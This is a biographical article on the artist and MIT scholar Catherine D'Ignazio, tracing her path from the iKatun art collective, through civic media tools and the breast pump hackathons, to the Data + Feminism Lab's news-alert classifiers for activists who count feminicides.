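# Catherine D'Ignazio: her career from the artist kanarinka to MIT's Data + Feminism Lab

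## Who is Catherine D'Ignazio, and what did she make as the artist kanarinka?

Catherine D'Ignazio is an American artist, programmer and scholar who works on data, technology and inequality. As of April 2026, she is an associate professor of urban science and planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, or MIT (HSLU, 2026). She also directs MIT's Data + Feminism Lab, which uses data and computation to work towards gender and racial justice. Her books are *Data Feminism* (2020), written with Lauren Klein, and *Counting Feminicide* (2024), about activists who record gender-related killings of women. In Tufts Now's *Data Is What We Make of It*, a 2022 profile from her old university, she defined data as "information that is systematically collected and tabulated", so a single fact becomes data only when it is grouped with others of a similar type. The same profile defines feminism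 as a belief in the equality of all genders, a commitment to act on that belief, and a heritage of scholarship and activism to learn from.

A few years earlier, in the Data Stories podcast episode *Feminist Data Visualization with Catherine D'Ignazio*, she had given a looser definition that named only the belief and the scholarship. She spent more time on a misunderstanding she kept meeting in audiences, explaining that feminist thought starts from gender but uses it to examine differences of power generally, including those of race, ability and sexuality.

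### Education and early programming

D'Ignazio grew up around computers and robots. Her father wrote science fiction and worked in educational technology, and she went to computer camp in elementary school, long before that was common. She told Data Stories that this background made her think, wrongly, that she already knew computer science, so she didn't study it. She majored in international relations at Tufts University, mostly because it let her take classes from many disciplines, and graduated in 1997. She says a psychology course there with Holly Taylor first showed her why visualization matters.

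The first dot-com boom was then near its height, and firms hired almost anyone with some computer skills as a programmer. D'Ignazio did technical work for her father's business, learned Java and Perl at a startup, and then became a freelancer. She did freelance software work for more than ten years, according to her MIT faculty biography, *Catherine D'Ignazio*.

She had grown somewhat impatient with software work and wanted to do something other than build project management systems for companies like Raytheon, the defence contractor, so she enrolled for a master of fine arts at Maine College of Art. Her biographies don't give a date for the degree, but a copy of her awards list in Wikipedia's *User:Kjvolp15/sandbox*, an unofficial draft page, includes a two-year scholarship to the programme for 2003 to 2005, which puts the degree at about 2005. She then taught for seven years in the Digital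 + Media graduate programme at Rhode Island School of Design, where she ran a research group on experimental geography, a field in which artists and geographers study places by doing things in them.

For roughly a decade she freelanced as a programmer, artist and teacher. An early biography in nmartproject's *Kanarinka* describes her as "a corporate coder by day, intermedia artist by afternoon and night". The arrangement stopped working once she had children, and in 2012 she went back to school at the MIT Media Lab.

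### iKatun and the Institute for Infinitely Small Things

D'Ignazio's art began before art school, while she was working in software. In 1999 she met Savic Rasovic at a local firm that made business management software for Fortune 500 companies. They began to wonder what they were doing with their lives, they told The Phoenix, a Boston weekly, and in 2000 they founded iKatun. *Katun* is a South Slavic word for a temporary village. They planned for a group to gather around a project and disperse when it ended, with the two founders looking after iKatun between projects. D'Ignazio worked under the name kanarinka, and Rasovic under the name pirun.

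They came away from the job interested in who gets to see what. D'Ignazio told Big Red & Shiny, a Boston art magazine, that she had thought about software that gives an executive total visibility of a company around the world, and about what that means for control. Their first works made fun of what such software promised. In 2002, at an exhibition in Harvard's Adams House, they posed as corporate sponsors and staffed a booth for †.com, a company selling software for online prayer with dot-com jargon such as "prayer alignment" and "spiritual management". Some visitors got angry, which pleased D'Ignazio. That autumn they built *Paradise* at the Boston Center for the Arts, an installation based on Dante's *Divine Comedy* that replaced religion with information. They had imagined something closer to a theme park, which would have cost $50,000 and needed 24 people to run it, but had to settle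 for one part. The 2003 exhibition *info@blah* brought together 22 artists who responded to information overload with rules, systems, maps and algorithms.

The Institute for Infinitely Small Things followed in 2004. iKatun, by then a non-profit, continued to organise and curate, while the Institute performed in streets and shopping malls. Anyone could join. According to iKatun, the group had 15 to 25 members at any one time, including architects, anthropologists, programmers and hula hoopers. They wore white lab coats with an infinity symbol on the back. The group's name came from the title of a French calculus book. D'Ignazio liked the title because it suggested approaching large things through tiny ones.

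In *Thinking small*, Cook (2008) called D'Ignazio and Rasovic the ringleaders of the Institute, whose members disliked the idea of a sole author. D'Ignazio told Big Red & Shiny that working collectively was a philosophical and political choice, and that the cult of individual self-expression sounded to her a lot like an advertisement for Coke. Two of the three works below, *Corporate Commands* and *The City Formerly Known as Cambridge*, are therefore the Institute's, while the evacuation runs are her own.

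### Corporate Commands

The Institute used "corporate command" to mean an advertising slogan in the imperative, such as "Just Do It". From 2004, the group obeyed these commands. *Corporate Commands*, a notice from the New York art and technology centre Eyebeam, describes a session. Participants walked the neighbourhood collecting commands, discussed them, chose one, performed it together as literally as they could, and recorded the results. Between sessions, the Institute kept an online International Database of Corporate Commands. McGarry's *Just Obey Your Ads* notes that the Institute invited researchers anywhere in the world to upload commands they had found.

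The best-known performance took place in Central Square, Cambridge, in 2004. A phone company's advertisement in a shop window urged customers to "rollover" their unused minutes, so members in lab coats lay down on the snowy pavement beneath it and rolled over. The same year, they followed the instruction "Go Play" by playing chess in front of a Gap store in the Copley Place mall. Nobody stopped them for an hour and a half, but on another visit to the mall they had to leave within seven minutes. At a festival in Montreal, they responded to a slogan that translates as "Give us four hours to save your life" and ended up helping a woman move out of the apartment she had shared with an abusive boyfriend. In all, the group gave more than 15 performances in the United States and Canada.

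The lab coats and logging made the performances look like research, but the results that members recalled are stories, and two visits were too few to show how a mall polices its visitors. D'Ignazio was firm that the performers should not try to persuade passers-by to campaign against corporations. She wanted them to start conversations using what was already around them in everyday life, and perhaps to find another way of being in a public place for a few minutes.

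### The City Formerly Known as Cambridge

The second work applied the same interest in public language to street names, and it is much better documented. The Institute invited residents of and visitors to Cambridge, Massachusetts, to rename any public place in the city and give a reason. Spacing's *The City Formerly Known as Cambridge* (2006) reprinted the project's initial research questions: what people would rename, what they would leave alone, which relationships to a place (antagonistic, personal, habitual, historical) would prompt a new name, and which places would attract the most renamings. The group, a little mischievously, equated the number of renamings with economic value.

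The project collected new names at 13 public events, starting in spring 2006. iKatun scheduled the last event for 16 June 2007, at the city's river festival, according to a newsletter forwarded to a mailing list as *Last chance to rename Cambridge! || New Project in Chicago* (Garrett, 2007). By then iKatun was already publishing the names and the reasons for them online. Hedberg Maps did the cartography for the printed map, the Institute for Infinitely Small Things' *The people's republic of Cambridge* (2008). The front shows only the new names, and an index on the back explains them.

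There were "over 330" names, according to the text on the published map. iKatun's project list has "over 300", but the map is the better authority.

Some of the entries are jokes, such as Chalk Street, which became Humpty Dumpty Street because a public works employee told the group to call it that. Others make a historical point. Massachusetts Avenue, for example, became Prince Hall Boulevard, after a prominent African American of the Revolutionary period. The Leventhal Map & Education Center's *Cambridge by any other name* quotes the map's question about whose history a city consecrates and whose it forgets, and notes that New England places mostly commemorate white men prominent in public affairs.

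The names on the map came from people who happened to turn up and chose to take part, so the map isn't a representative poll. Other afternoons would have produced different names. But the Institute printed the reasons alongside the names, so readers can see whether each name came from vanity, a grievance or a forgotten history. D'Ignazio called the map "a useless map" in the title of a 2011 book chapter.

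### It takes 154,000 breaths to evacuate Boston

In 2006 Boston installed an $827,500 emergency evacuation system with signs along its routes. The following spring D'Ignazio set out to run the whole system and measure the distance in breaths. Rhizome's launch notice, *It takes 154,000 breaths to evacuate Boston* (2007), presents the project as an attempt to measure collective fear after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Amado (2007) writes in *Anxiety Art's Escape Route* that D'Ignazio counted her breaths as she ran and amplified them into the street through a microphone and speaker. In a companion piece, *Are We Ready Yet?*, D'Ignazio taped low-power FM transmitters to her body, which jammed the major stations on radios within about 100 feet with the sound of her panting.

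D'Ignazio completed the route in 26 runs, covering about 100 miles over more than two months, according to the catalogue of the touring exhibition *Experimental Geography*, which the Wikipedia draft reproduces. She says she ran the entire system, though a reviewer for The Phoenix wrote in 2008 that she had jogged most of it.

The total of 154,000 breaths is harder to accept. It was already in the title when the launch notice went out, before the runs were finished. Over 100 miles, it would mean 1,540 breaths a mile, so a runner doing ten-minute miles would need to breathe about 154 times a minute, perhaps three times the rate of hard exercise. Counting the in-breath and the out-breath separately would close only part of that gap. On her website, D'Ignazio wrote of "tens of thousands of breaths" (quoted in walk listen create's *It takes 154,000 breaths to evacuate Boston*), which fits the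 distance much better. The number in the title is probably an early estimate, or a figure never meant as a count.

A breath count tracks distance and exertion, and nothing in the procedure distinguishes the effect of fear from that of a steep hill. It measures fear only as a metaphor, and the gallery versions relied on that metaphor. For *Experimental Geography* she made 26 glass jars, one for each run. Each jar was sized to the number of breaths and held a small speaker playing the recording.

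In 2008, she laid a map of the routes across the floor of Boston's Institute of Contemporary Art (ICA) and played the breathing through directional speakers. She told Nash (2008), in *2008 ICA FOSTER PRIZE FINALISTS*, that photographs of herself running would have had none of the psychological weight she wanted. So she added a video, *Exit Strategy*, in which she heads for every door in the museum, one after another, but the video always cuts before she gets through. The Phoenix's reviewer found the combination of slamming doors and breathing "very effective, and terribly unpleasant".

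### Rules, publics and records

The three works follow a similar procedure. D'Ignazio or the group sets a simple rule (obey the slogan, rename the place, count the breaths), carries it out among strangers, and keeps the results as a record that others can consult. This is an interpretation, but parts of it come from her own statements. In her statement in Tanne Foundation's *kanarinka (Catherine D'Ignazio)* (2010), she describes encounters between audiences as "a research strategy" for answering questions, and the resulting archives as the place where small encounters resonate together. An earlier note in The NEXT's *kanarinka*, an archive entry for her internet art, mentions her interest in making up rules for sampling raw data. In 2005 she collected her sweat on paper during runs and traced its outlines using an algorithm that set how many minutes she spent on each colour.

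The evacuation runs fit least well, since the public only overhears them. She told Nash, laughing, that she had been "tired of talking to people". She later defined data as things that somebody has systematically collected and tabulated, and the indexed street names and the database of slogans meet that definition more easily than the stories from the mall.

She does not seem to have thought of these projects as data work while she was making them. She told Data Stories that when Emerson College advertised a post in data visualization, she looked back over her old projects and realised that many of them had been data visualization.

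### Art honours

iKatun won a competition for internet art from Turbulence.org in 2003, and Turbulence commissioned its online work */reimaginings/*, which appeared the next year with support from the LEF Foundation. LEF made iKatun a further grant in 2007, from its Contemporary Work Fund. In 2008 the New England chapter of the International Association of Art Critics gave D'Ignazio an award for a performance of the previous year.

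The ICA named her one of four finalists for its 2008 James and Audrey Foster Prize, for Boston-area artists of exceptional promise. Her biographies usually date this to 2009, because the finalists' exhibition ran from November 2008 to March 2009 and the museum announced the result in January. Andrew Witkin won the $25,000 prize, as Big Red & Shiny's *ANDREW WITKIN WINS ICA FOSTER PRIZE* (2009) reported, and the other finalists received $1,500 each. She received a Tanne Foundation award in 2010 and a second commission from Turbulence in 2012, the year she became a student again.

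## What did she build and study in civic media at MIT and Emerson College?

In 2012 D'Ignazio joined the Center for Civic Media, a group at the MIT Media Lab that made and studied media and software to help people take part in public life. Ethan Zuckerman led the center and supervised her thesis. Zuckerman announced in 2019 that he would leave MIT over the Media Lab's ties to the financier Jeffrey Epstein, and the center closed the following year.

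D'Ignazio could no longer sustain three parallel careers. In *A Data Designer Driven to Collaborate with Communities*, published by MIT's Department of Urban Studies and Planning, she calls the Media Lab the place where she could "converge all those interests".

She worked at the center as a research assistant, earned her master of science in 2014 and stayed on as a research affiliate. She then became assistant professor of data visualization and civic media in the journalism department at Emerson College in Boston. Her biographies don't give a start date, but she most likely began in the autumn after her degree, and she was there by December 2015, when she submitted a paper from an Emerson address. In 2016 she was also a fellow of Emerson's Engagement Lab, a research group on technology and civic participation. MIT's annual report *Department of Urban Studies and Planning* (2020) lists her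 as one of the lab's faculty directors before she left for MIT in January 2020. Because she kept her affiliation with Zuckerman's center, several of the projects below belonged to both institutions.

### Finding the place a news story is about

*CLIFF-CLAVIN* (D'Ignazio, Bhargava and colleagues, 2014) describes software that automatically sorts large numbers of news articles by place, to show which parts of the world the news covers. Rahul Bhargava, a researcher at the center, became one of D'Ignazio's regular collaborators.

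The software first finds names by running each article through CoreNLP, a free language-processing program from Stanford that marks people, organisations and places. Users can choose a quick setting that misses some words for a place's inhabitants, such as "Parisian", or one that catches most of them but runs about 30% slower. CLAVIN, an open-source program from Berico Technologies, then looks up each place name in a gazetteer, an index of the world's places with their coordinates. Many names have several entries. "Paris", for example, could be the French capital or the town in Texas. According to Data Culture Group's *CLIFF CLAVIN*, the team added rules for choosing between entries that suit the way journalists write.

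The team also added what they called focus, the place an article is mainly about. A story about a flood in Jakarta might quote a scientist in London and a charity in Geneva, but an editor would file it under Jakarta. The software assumes that the place an article mentions most often is its focus. That works for the flood, but it could easily fail for a report on a village crime that mostly quotes ministers in the capital.

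Before extending CLAVIN, the team compared several existing tools for accuracy and suitability for newsrooms and media researchers. They built their own tool mainly for Media Cloud, a set of programs for analysing news coverage, and released the code for others to use.

### Terra Incognita

In her thesis, D'Ignazio asked the same question about individual readers: which places did their news leave out? MIT's library lists the thesis, *Engineering serendipity* (2014), under her artist's name, Kanarinka. The title phrase comes from Zuckerman's book *Rewire*, which ends by suggesting that designers could deliberately arrange chance encounters with unfamiliar information. The worry was that people seek out what they already agree with, and that personalised feeds then give them more of it. In *Terra Incognita*, a case study of the project, D'Ignazio admits that the research on this was inconclusive,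 and that some studies had found people's contacts more diverse online than offline.

Terra Incognita was a Chrome extension that replaced the blank page in each new tab with one of the world's 1,000 most populous cities, chosen from those the user had not yet read about. A new tab might show Chelyabinsk or Belo Horizonte, with a few stories to read and a large red button that led to a random one. A bar along the bottom showed which cities the user had already read about.

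The stories came from other users' reading, articles trending online, the international blogging community Global Voices, an open call for suggestions, and articles people had saved with the service Instapaper. But about 200 of the 1,000 cities were in China, and these sources had very little in English about the medium-sized ones. Chunhua Zhang, a Chinese media scholar, helped the team compile a list of English-language news sources for those cities by hand.

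From May to July 2014, 170 people took part in a study of the extension. D'Ignazio compared the places they read about before and after they began using it, and surveyed them about their ties to other countries. The extension failed on the main measure, since users in aggregate did not read about a wider range of places.

The survey results were more favorable. Of the users, 87.5% said they had learned about a new place, 63% thought the extension had made them reflect on the geography of their reading, and 43% had shared a story they found through it. Except perhaps for the sharing, these figures are based on users' impressions of themselves, and people who installed a world-news extension were probably already curious about the world.

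Users with more friends, family and experience abroad read about more places. Each 10% rise on an index of such ties was associated with a 2% rise in the geographic diversity of their reading, and the index accounted for 16% of the variation between users. D'Ignazio concluded that designers should combine information with in-person meetings. One of her examples was Conflict Kitchen, a Pittsburgh takeaway that served food from countries in conflict with the United States and printed interviews on the wrappers.

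She also decided that she had been unrealistic to expect such a small interruption to change anyone's habits. She proposed judging tools like this by stages, from awareness through curiosity and engagement to a change in behaviour. This is sensible advice for future designers but weaker as a verdict on Terra Incognita, because she had set up the study to look for a change in behaviour and turned to the earlier stages after finding none.

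### DataBasic

At Emerson, D'Ignazio taught people who had never worked with data, and Bhargava was doing similar work at MIT. Both found the tools for beginners lacking. D'Ignazio told Journalism.co.uk, in *Making data more human with DataBasic*, that many tools focus on producing a beautiful visualization and leave people unsure how it was made. With a grant from the Knight Foundation's Prototype Fund, the two built DataBasic, a free set of web tools for students, journalists, non-profit staff, community activists and artists.

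In *DataBasic*, D'Ignazio and Bhargava (2016) define data literacy as the ability to read, work with, analyse and argue with data as part of a larger inquiry. They distinguish tools that are easy to use from tools that teach. They designed each of their own tools to do one thing, come with a guided activity, look inviting and point towards harder tools. Their approach drew on Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who taught literacy through issues that mattered to his students, and on Seymour Papert, who designed small computer worlds for children to learn in.

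WordCounter lists the most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in a text. WTFcsv takes a spreadsheet file and draws a picture of each column, using a histogram for numbers, a timeline for dates, and a bar chart or word cloud for text. Each picture flips over to show figures such as the average and the number of missing entries.

SameDiff compares two documents, showing which words they share and which appear in only one, and gives them a score called cosine similarity. The score is (*a*·*b*)/(|*a*||*b*|), where *a* and *b* are lists of each document's word counts. It is 0 if the documents have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. The suite had four tools by the time D'Ignazio described it for Public Lab, a community that makes cheap environmental sensors.

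In the WordCounter exercise, students work in groups of three and have 20 minutes to choose some artists, run their lyrics through the tool, find a story in the counts and draw it with crayons on a large pad. One group hypothesized that rappers were more narcissistic than other musicians. They counted how often various artists mentioned themselves and found that Katy Perry wasn't very different from Jay-Z and Kanye West. They used their drawing to make that argument to the rest of the class. The phrase tables show how a singer uses a word, which a count alone does not. Elvis Presley, for instance, uses "love" mostly in "I love you", "in love with" and "love with you".

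In the spreadsheet exercise, students think of questions without answering them. Given a list of UFO sightings in Massachusetts, one group wondered if people were seeing commercial aircraft, and realized they would need flight paths from the aviation authority to check. A group with the Titanic's passenger list asked whether the list was correct. Another asked what the column headed "parch" meant (it counts the parents and children travelling with each passenger). The students couldn't answer either question from the file, so the discussion turned to where data comes from and how to verify it, sometimes with a phone call.

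D'Ignazio and Bhargava tested all three tools with 25 people at a two-hour workshop in November 2015. More than half left feeling at least slightly more comfortable about analysing text. Depending on the tool, 60% to 82% rated it easy, and 69% to 79% thought it would be useful in their work. The workshop was small and had no comparison group, and its exit survey measured how confident people felt without testing their skill.

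The designers acknowledged that many participants couldn't see how WordCounter differed from an ordinary word-cloud generator. The SameDiff activity, in which groups wrote a duet for two singers such as Katy Perry and Iron Maiden, got the most laughs, but the designers doubted that it taught much about comparing texts. One participant questioned whether the tools taught "independent thought or asking good questions".

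They then ran DataBasic workshops for city governments, non-profits, artists and others. Bhargava later worked with D'Ignazio on the feminicide tools and now leads the Data Culture Group at Northeastern University.

### Water quality and sea level

D'Ignazio kept making art during these years, now explicitly about data. MIT lists sculptures that talked and tweeted about water quality, and "walking data visualizations" in which she led people on foot to picture future sea-level rise. She was then an organiser with Public Lab and was exploring how journalists might tell stories with home-made environmental sensors. The walks clearly grew out of her 2007 evacuation runs, but this time the public took part.

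### The breast pump hackathons

D'Ignazio's project that drew the most attention began when she was a graduate student at the Media Lab with a new baby. The building was full of transparent partitions, and she had nowhere to pump milk except a bathroom floor. She told Jones, in *Building A Better Breast Pump Should Be Everyone’s Hackathon Challenge*, that she wondered why she was sitting on the floor at one of the world's most elite engineering schools. She took the problem to Alexis Hope, a designer at the Media Lab, and they organised a hackathon, where teams build prototypes in a few days and usually compete for prizes.

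They started with a meeting of about 25 midwives, mothers, lactation consultants, researchers, designers and engineers. A blog post about the meeting asked for ideas and drew 1,136 messages, most from mothers who had used a pump. In *A Feminist HCI Approach to Designing Postpartum Technologies* (2016), D'Ignazio, Hope and colleagues treated these messages as expert knowledge. (HCI is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology.) Three researchers read all the messages, and one sorted them into 30 themes. The word "hate" appeared 77 times and "pain" 60 times.

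In the messages, what women wanted from a pump also depended on their jobs. Office workers wanted a pump quiet enough for phone calls. Women in shops, schools, factories and the military wanted a silent one they could wear, because they might not get a break. Ten of the 30 themes had nothing to do with the pump itself. Women wrote about going back to work, hiding in closets and cars, and feeling that they had failed.

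The "Make the Breast Pump Not Suck" hackathon took place at the Media Lab in September 2014, with about 150 participants and some babies. The organisers covered a wall with mothers' ideas, and the judges considered how well each team had used them. Participants took apart pumps that manufacturers had donated. The Mighty Mom utility belt, a wearable pump that logged the user's data, won the first prize of $3,000 and a trip to Silicon Valley to pitch to investors. Other winners included a bra that helped women express milk without a pump and an open hardware platform that connected women with lactation consultants.

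The first hackathon was a great success with the press, and companies took notice. At the second, D'Ignazio said that two firms had told the organisers they had released a new pump based on the first event. But she had come to think that the first hackathon had served the wrong people. She told Jones that the innovators had assumed women had a private office and a power outlet. The participants had been mostly white, and one result was a pump costing about $1,000. According to Wonderland (2018), D'Ignazio said "We cannot innovate for the 1 percent" and told the second hackathon that new designs were selling for $359 to $939, which mostly white women with office jobs could afford.

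The mothers' archive had a related weakness. The organisers had not collected demographic data, so they couldn't tell whose problems the 1,136 messages described.

In *Hackathons as participatory design* (2019), Hope, D'Ignazio and colleagues describe what had worked and what hadn't, and how they restructured the event around equity and whole systems instead of a single device. Hope and D'Ignazio brought in Kate Krontiris to lead research, Jennifer Roberts to lead equity and inclusion, and Rebecca Michelson to manage the project. In the year before the event, the researchers interviewed low-income women about feeding their babies. The organisers also recruited four community teams led by women, from Boston, Detroit, Tupelo in Mississippi, and New Mexico, who brought problems they had chosen themselves.

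The New Mexico team's work shows what that changed. Its leader, Rachael Lorenzo, had missed Pueblo ceremonies as a new mother because she couldn't easily breastfeed in traditional dress. According to Women's eNews' *MIT Shows How to ‘Make the Breast Pump Not Suck’ for Women of Color* (2018), her team worked with Pueblo seamstresses on dresses with a crossover top or hidden clasps. An engineer reading the 2014 messages probably wouldn't have thought of this solution, which didn't involve a pump.

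More than 175 people came to the second hackathon, on 27–29 April 2018. MIT News' *Addressing bias, inequality, and accessibility in breastfeeding* reported that about 70% of participants were people of colour and that over two-thirds of the 29 teams worked on racial, economic or social equity. The organisers replaced first, second and third place with 12 awards. One went to Irth, an app that had been in development for about seven months. It collects parents' accounts of their hospital care and lets users filter them by race, income and other characteristics. Its founder, the journalist Kimberly Seals Allers, was also the hackathon's communications strategist. Alongside the hackathon, the health policy consultant Binta Beard ran a summit on paid family leave, since a quarter of American women return to work within ten days of giving birth.

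These numbers describe who came and what they worked on, but not whether the projects reached the parents they were for, which is what critics of hackathons usually question. Even in 2014, MIT News warned that many ideas from such events never mature, because their creators have other jobs and lose access to institutional support. How We Get To Next, a magazine about the future of technology, argued that a hackathon cannot replace the time, money and labour of industrial research, though it can start a public conversation and reduce stigma. Scholars have also objected that the format excludes people with children or inflexible jobs and favours inventing something new over maintaining what exists.

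Allers, who called pumps "a necessary evil," had a more basic worry, telling Jones that enthusiasm for them could distract from the real injustice of women having to go back to work two weeks after giving birth. Medela, a pump manufacturer, sponsored a prize in 2014 and, like the W.K. Kellogg Foundation, helped fund the 2018 event.

The organisers accepted much of this criticism. They addressed the childcare problem by welcoming babies, and responded to Allers's point about leave with the summit. They also argued that a hackathon has uses other than making finished products. In *The Personal is Political*, D'Ignazio, Michelson and colleagues present their hackathon as feminist consciousness raising, in which women compare private troubles and come to see a common political cause. Hope and her co-authors likewise valued play and joy as ways to build relationships between people who would not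 normally meet.

This argument has some merit, given how many of the women who wrote in 2014 had blamed themselves. D'Ignazio also made it about Terra Incognita, where she fell back on awareness when behaviour didn't change. But the organisers of the 2018 event had planned for relationships and policy from the start, so it is fairer to judge the event by those. The hardest test is leave policy, which D'Ignazio set herself when she said in her opening speech that there would be "no meaningful change" in what mothers faced until the country fixed it.

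## How did the Data + Feminism Lab begin, and what has it produced?

In 2018 MIT approved an undergraduate major combining city planning with computer science, and its Department of Urban Studies and Planning (DUSP) began looking for two professors of urban science to support it. Andres Sevtsuk, who studies how people move around cities, started in autumn 2019. D'Ignazio, the second hire, joined in January 2020, according to MIT's annual report. Tufts Now gives the year as 2019, perhaps because MIT had already announced her appointment in its 2018–2019 report. In her first year she taught the course "Urban Science for Public Good: Gender and Racial Equity in Artificial Intelligence".

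The Data + Feminism Lab existed by July 2020, when the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock became a research scientist at MIT and MIT mentioned an existing affiliation with the lab. D'Ignazio therefore probably set it up within months of arriving at MIT. Its stated focus is questions of "space and place", which explains why it is in a planning department.

The lab's largest project is Data Against Feminicide. In *Honorary Mention*, an Ars Electronica prize entry, the project's organisers name 17 students and alumni who have worked on it. They also thank the US National Science Foundation, MIT's Department of Urban Studies and Planning, Queen Mary University of London's business school and the Latin American Initiative for Open Data for their support of the project.

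### Writing *Data Feminism*

MIT Press published *Data Feminism* in March 2020, two months after D'Ignazio started at MIT. Patsy Baudoin, an MIT librarian, had introduced her to Lauren Klein, a digital humanities scholar now at Emory University. The two wrote a short paper on feminist data visualization in 2016, then the book. They put a draft online for public comment. They also set targets for how many of the people and projects they cited would come from groups such as women and people of colour, and audited the book against those targets.

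The lab still uses two terms from the book. "Missing data" is information that matters to the wellbeing of a large group but that no institution has prioritized collecting. "Counterdata" is what activists, journalists or residents collect to fill the gap and challenge whoever left it. Low numbers can also mislead. D'Ignazio told MIT's Department of Urban Studies and Planning that the colleges with the lowest reported rates of sexual assault might be the ones where survivors find it hardest to report.

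### How activists count feminicide

Feminicide is the gender-related killing of women and girls. Latin American activists and scholars adopted the term *feminicidio* to include the state's role in these deaths, through neglect or complicity. Official figures are often incomplete, and many governments record the killings as homicides, without the circumstances. Activists have therefore built their own databases, mostly from news reports. The lab has catalogued more than 150 such efforts around the world.

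Data Against Feminicide, which began in 2019 or 2020, brings these activists together, studies how they work and designs tools with them. It does not collect cases itself. *Data against feminicide*, an early summary by D'Ignazio, Fumega and Suárez Val, gives another aim, to help standardise the data where appropriate. Silvana Fumega is an Argentine specialist in public information and data, and Helena Suárez Val has recorded feminicides in Uruguay since 2015. Isadora Cruxên, who studies political mobilisation at Queen Mary University of London, is now the fourth lead organiser.

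The team started by interviewing 15 people from ten projects in Uruguay, Bolivia, Brazil, Spain, Puerto Rico and the mainland United States between June and August 2020. *Feminicide and counterdata production* (D'Ignazio, Cruxên and colleagues, 2022) divides the work the interviewees described into researching, recording and remembering.

Seven of the ten projects found cases mainly through the news. Suárez Val, for example, used a long search query that paired words for killing with words for women. It included phrases she would never use, such as "man dressed as a woman", because reporters used them. Even a careful query brings up killings in other countries and deaths unrelated to gender, and an activist has to read through them all. Six projects had tried automated services like Google Alerts, but these returned duplicates and missed small local papers. Carmen Castelló in Puerto Rico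 gave up on alerts and went back to printed newspapers and television news.

Activists have to keep following a case after they find it, because first reports are often wrong, an injured woman may die weeks later, and a prosecution may take years. They also change what they record as they learn more. Annita Lucchesi's Sovereign Bodies Institute, which documents missing and murdered Indigenous people, had 4,000 cases to revisit whenever it added a new field. One field records whether a woman was killed within 50 miles of an extractive industry, since Indigenous communities have linked such sites to sexual violence. Dawn Wilcox of Women Count USA stopped recording how many children each woman had because she wanted the women to matter in their own right.

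These choices affect the totals. Uma por Uma, a Brazilian project, counted dozens more gender-related killings than the authorities had classified as feminicide. Part of that gap comes from definitions, since activists often deliberately use a broader one than the law does. Publishing the data can also raise concerns. Cuántas Más in Bolivia took its map of killings offline for fear of stigmatising the regions where killings were most common.

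All the activists talked about the emotional strain of reading about violent deaths every day, and about why they kept going. Lucchesi remembered a woman who cried when she learned that the institute would list her mother. The mother had always felt that she didn't matter, and the daughter said that for her mother "to finally count to someone" meant everything.

Suárez Val co-wrote the study and was also interviewed for it, and the team described itself as working from within the movement. This gave the researchers access and detail, but they did not set out to check how complete or accurate the databases were. A later paper, *Geographies of missing data*, extended the research to 33 monitoring efforts.

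### Building the alerts

The interviews suggested that software could find likely cases and spare activists some of the reading. In August 2020, *Feminicide & machine learning*, by D'Ignazio, Suárez Val and colleagues, proposed automating part of the search. Two activist groups became the lab's main design partners.

The researchers and activists first collected articles and labelled each one as relevant or not. About 400 labelled articles went into the default English model, and about 400 into the Spanish one. An early version used naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as separate evidence. The team then switched to logistic regression, which gives each article a probability of being about feminicide:

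*p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*x* + *b*)</sup>)

Here *x* is a list of numbers representing the article's text, and the program learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from the labelled examples.

*News as Data for Activists* (Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes the longer process that the classifier is part of. Each group chooses its search words, language, region and news sources. Every day, the system runs that search through Google Alerts, the commercial service NewsCatcher, and Media Cloud, the news archive for which D'Ignazio and Bhargava had built their place-finding software in 2014. Media Cloud follows more than 60,000 sources, and the team added local outlets that activists were already checking by hand.

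The system then downloads each article, scores it, and by default keeps those that score at least 0.75. It picks out names, ages and dates, and uses them with the headlines and publication dates to group stories that seem to be about the same killing. Activists had asked for this because reading about the same death many times was exhausting. The system then emails the group a list of links. The activists still decide what counts as a case and enter it themselves, with help from a browser extension that highlights names, places, ages and dates in an article.

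### A pilot that worked for some groups

In *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection*, Dogan (2022) reports that the classifier labeled 81% of 74 test articles correctly and found 93% of the relevant ones. Those figures imply about 14 mistakes, at most five of which were missed articles, so most were false alarms. False alarms are probably less harmful, since activists can discard irrelevant stories but would never see the missed ones. Still, 74 articles is a small test, and it couldn't show how the model would handle thousands of ordinary news stories a day.

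In spring 2021 seven groups, four in the United States and three in Latin America, used the tools for eight weeks. They filled in weekly surveys and met the researchers halfway through and at the end. The four groups that tracked all feminicides in their area found several cases a week and said the alerts saved time.

The other three groups, all in the United States, tracked killings of Black women, killings of Black women by police, and missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls. They sometimes received no relevant articles and sometimes far too many irrelevant ones. These groups gave average scores of 2.83, 2.75 and 2.55 on a scale of 1 to 5 when asked whether the tools had made the week's work easier or less taxing, while the others averaged 3.86. The sample is tiny, but the scores match what the groups told the researchers.

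Dogan, then a student in the lab, suggested several causes. Too few of the training articles may have been about Black and Indigenous women, and the general search query may have missed relevant articles. Journalists also write about these victims differently, or don't write about them at all. The team had consulted activists from the beginning, and Dogan concluded that participation could not fully prevent this kind of failure.

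The lab went back to two of the groups to build new models. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes repeated rounds of labelling that targeted the models' weaknesses and reopened the question of who "feminicide" includes. For police killings, the team combined two classifiers. One, trained on all the articles, identifies articles about police violence. The other, trained only on those about police violence, separates killings of women from the rest. Bhargava and colleagues found in early evaluations that these specialised models returned a much higher proportion of relevant stories.

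A better classifier can't fix gaps in news coverage, though. Reports often omit a victim's race or misgender a trans woman, so the model has nothing to detect. Some Black and Indigenous outlets publish only on Facebook, by text message or as PDFs, which the system can't collect. The tool therefore gives the least help to the groups with the least news coverage.

By 2022, 26 groups had set up projects, and the system was processing around 100,000 stories a day. Women Count USA's search matched roughly 15,000 a day, of which the classifier kept 0.94%, leaving about 140 to read. For Mumalá, an Argentine group, it kept 9% of about 800 matches, or about 70. Wilcox wrote in one weekly survey, "I found 38 cases this week and from sources I had never seen before!"

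This evidence comes from users' own reports, and the researchers didn't compare the groups with similar ones that lacked the tool. But new cases from unfamiliar sources are a concrete result, and harder to attribute to politeness than a good survey score. Reliability was also a problem. During a long Media Cloud outage in late 2021 and early 2022, the alerts stopped delivering stories for more than three months, and use fell. Bhargava and colleagues also asked who should own and maintain a tool that activists rely on but a university runs.

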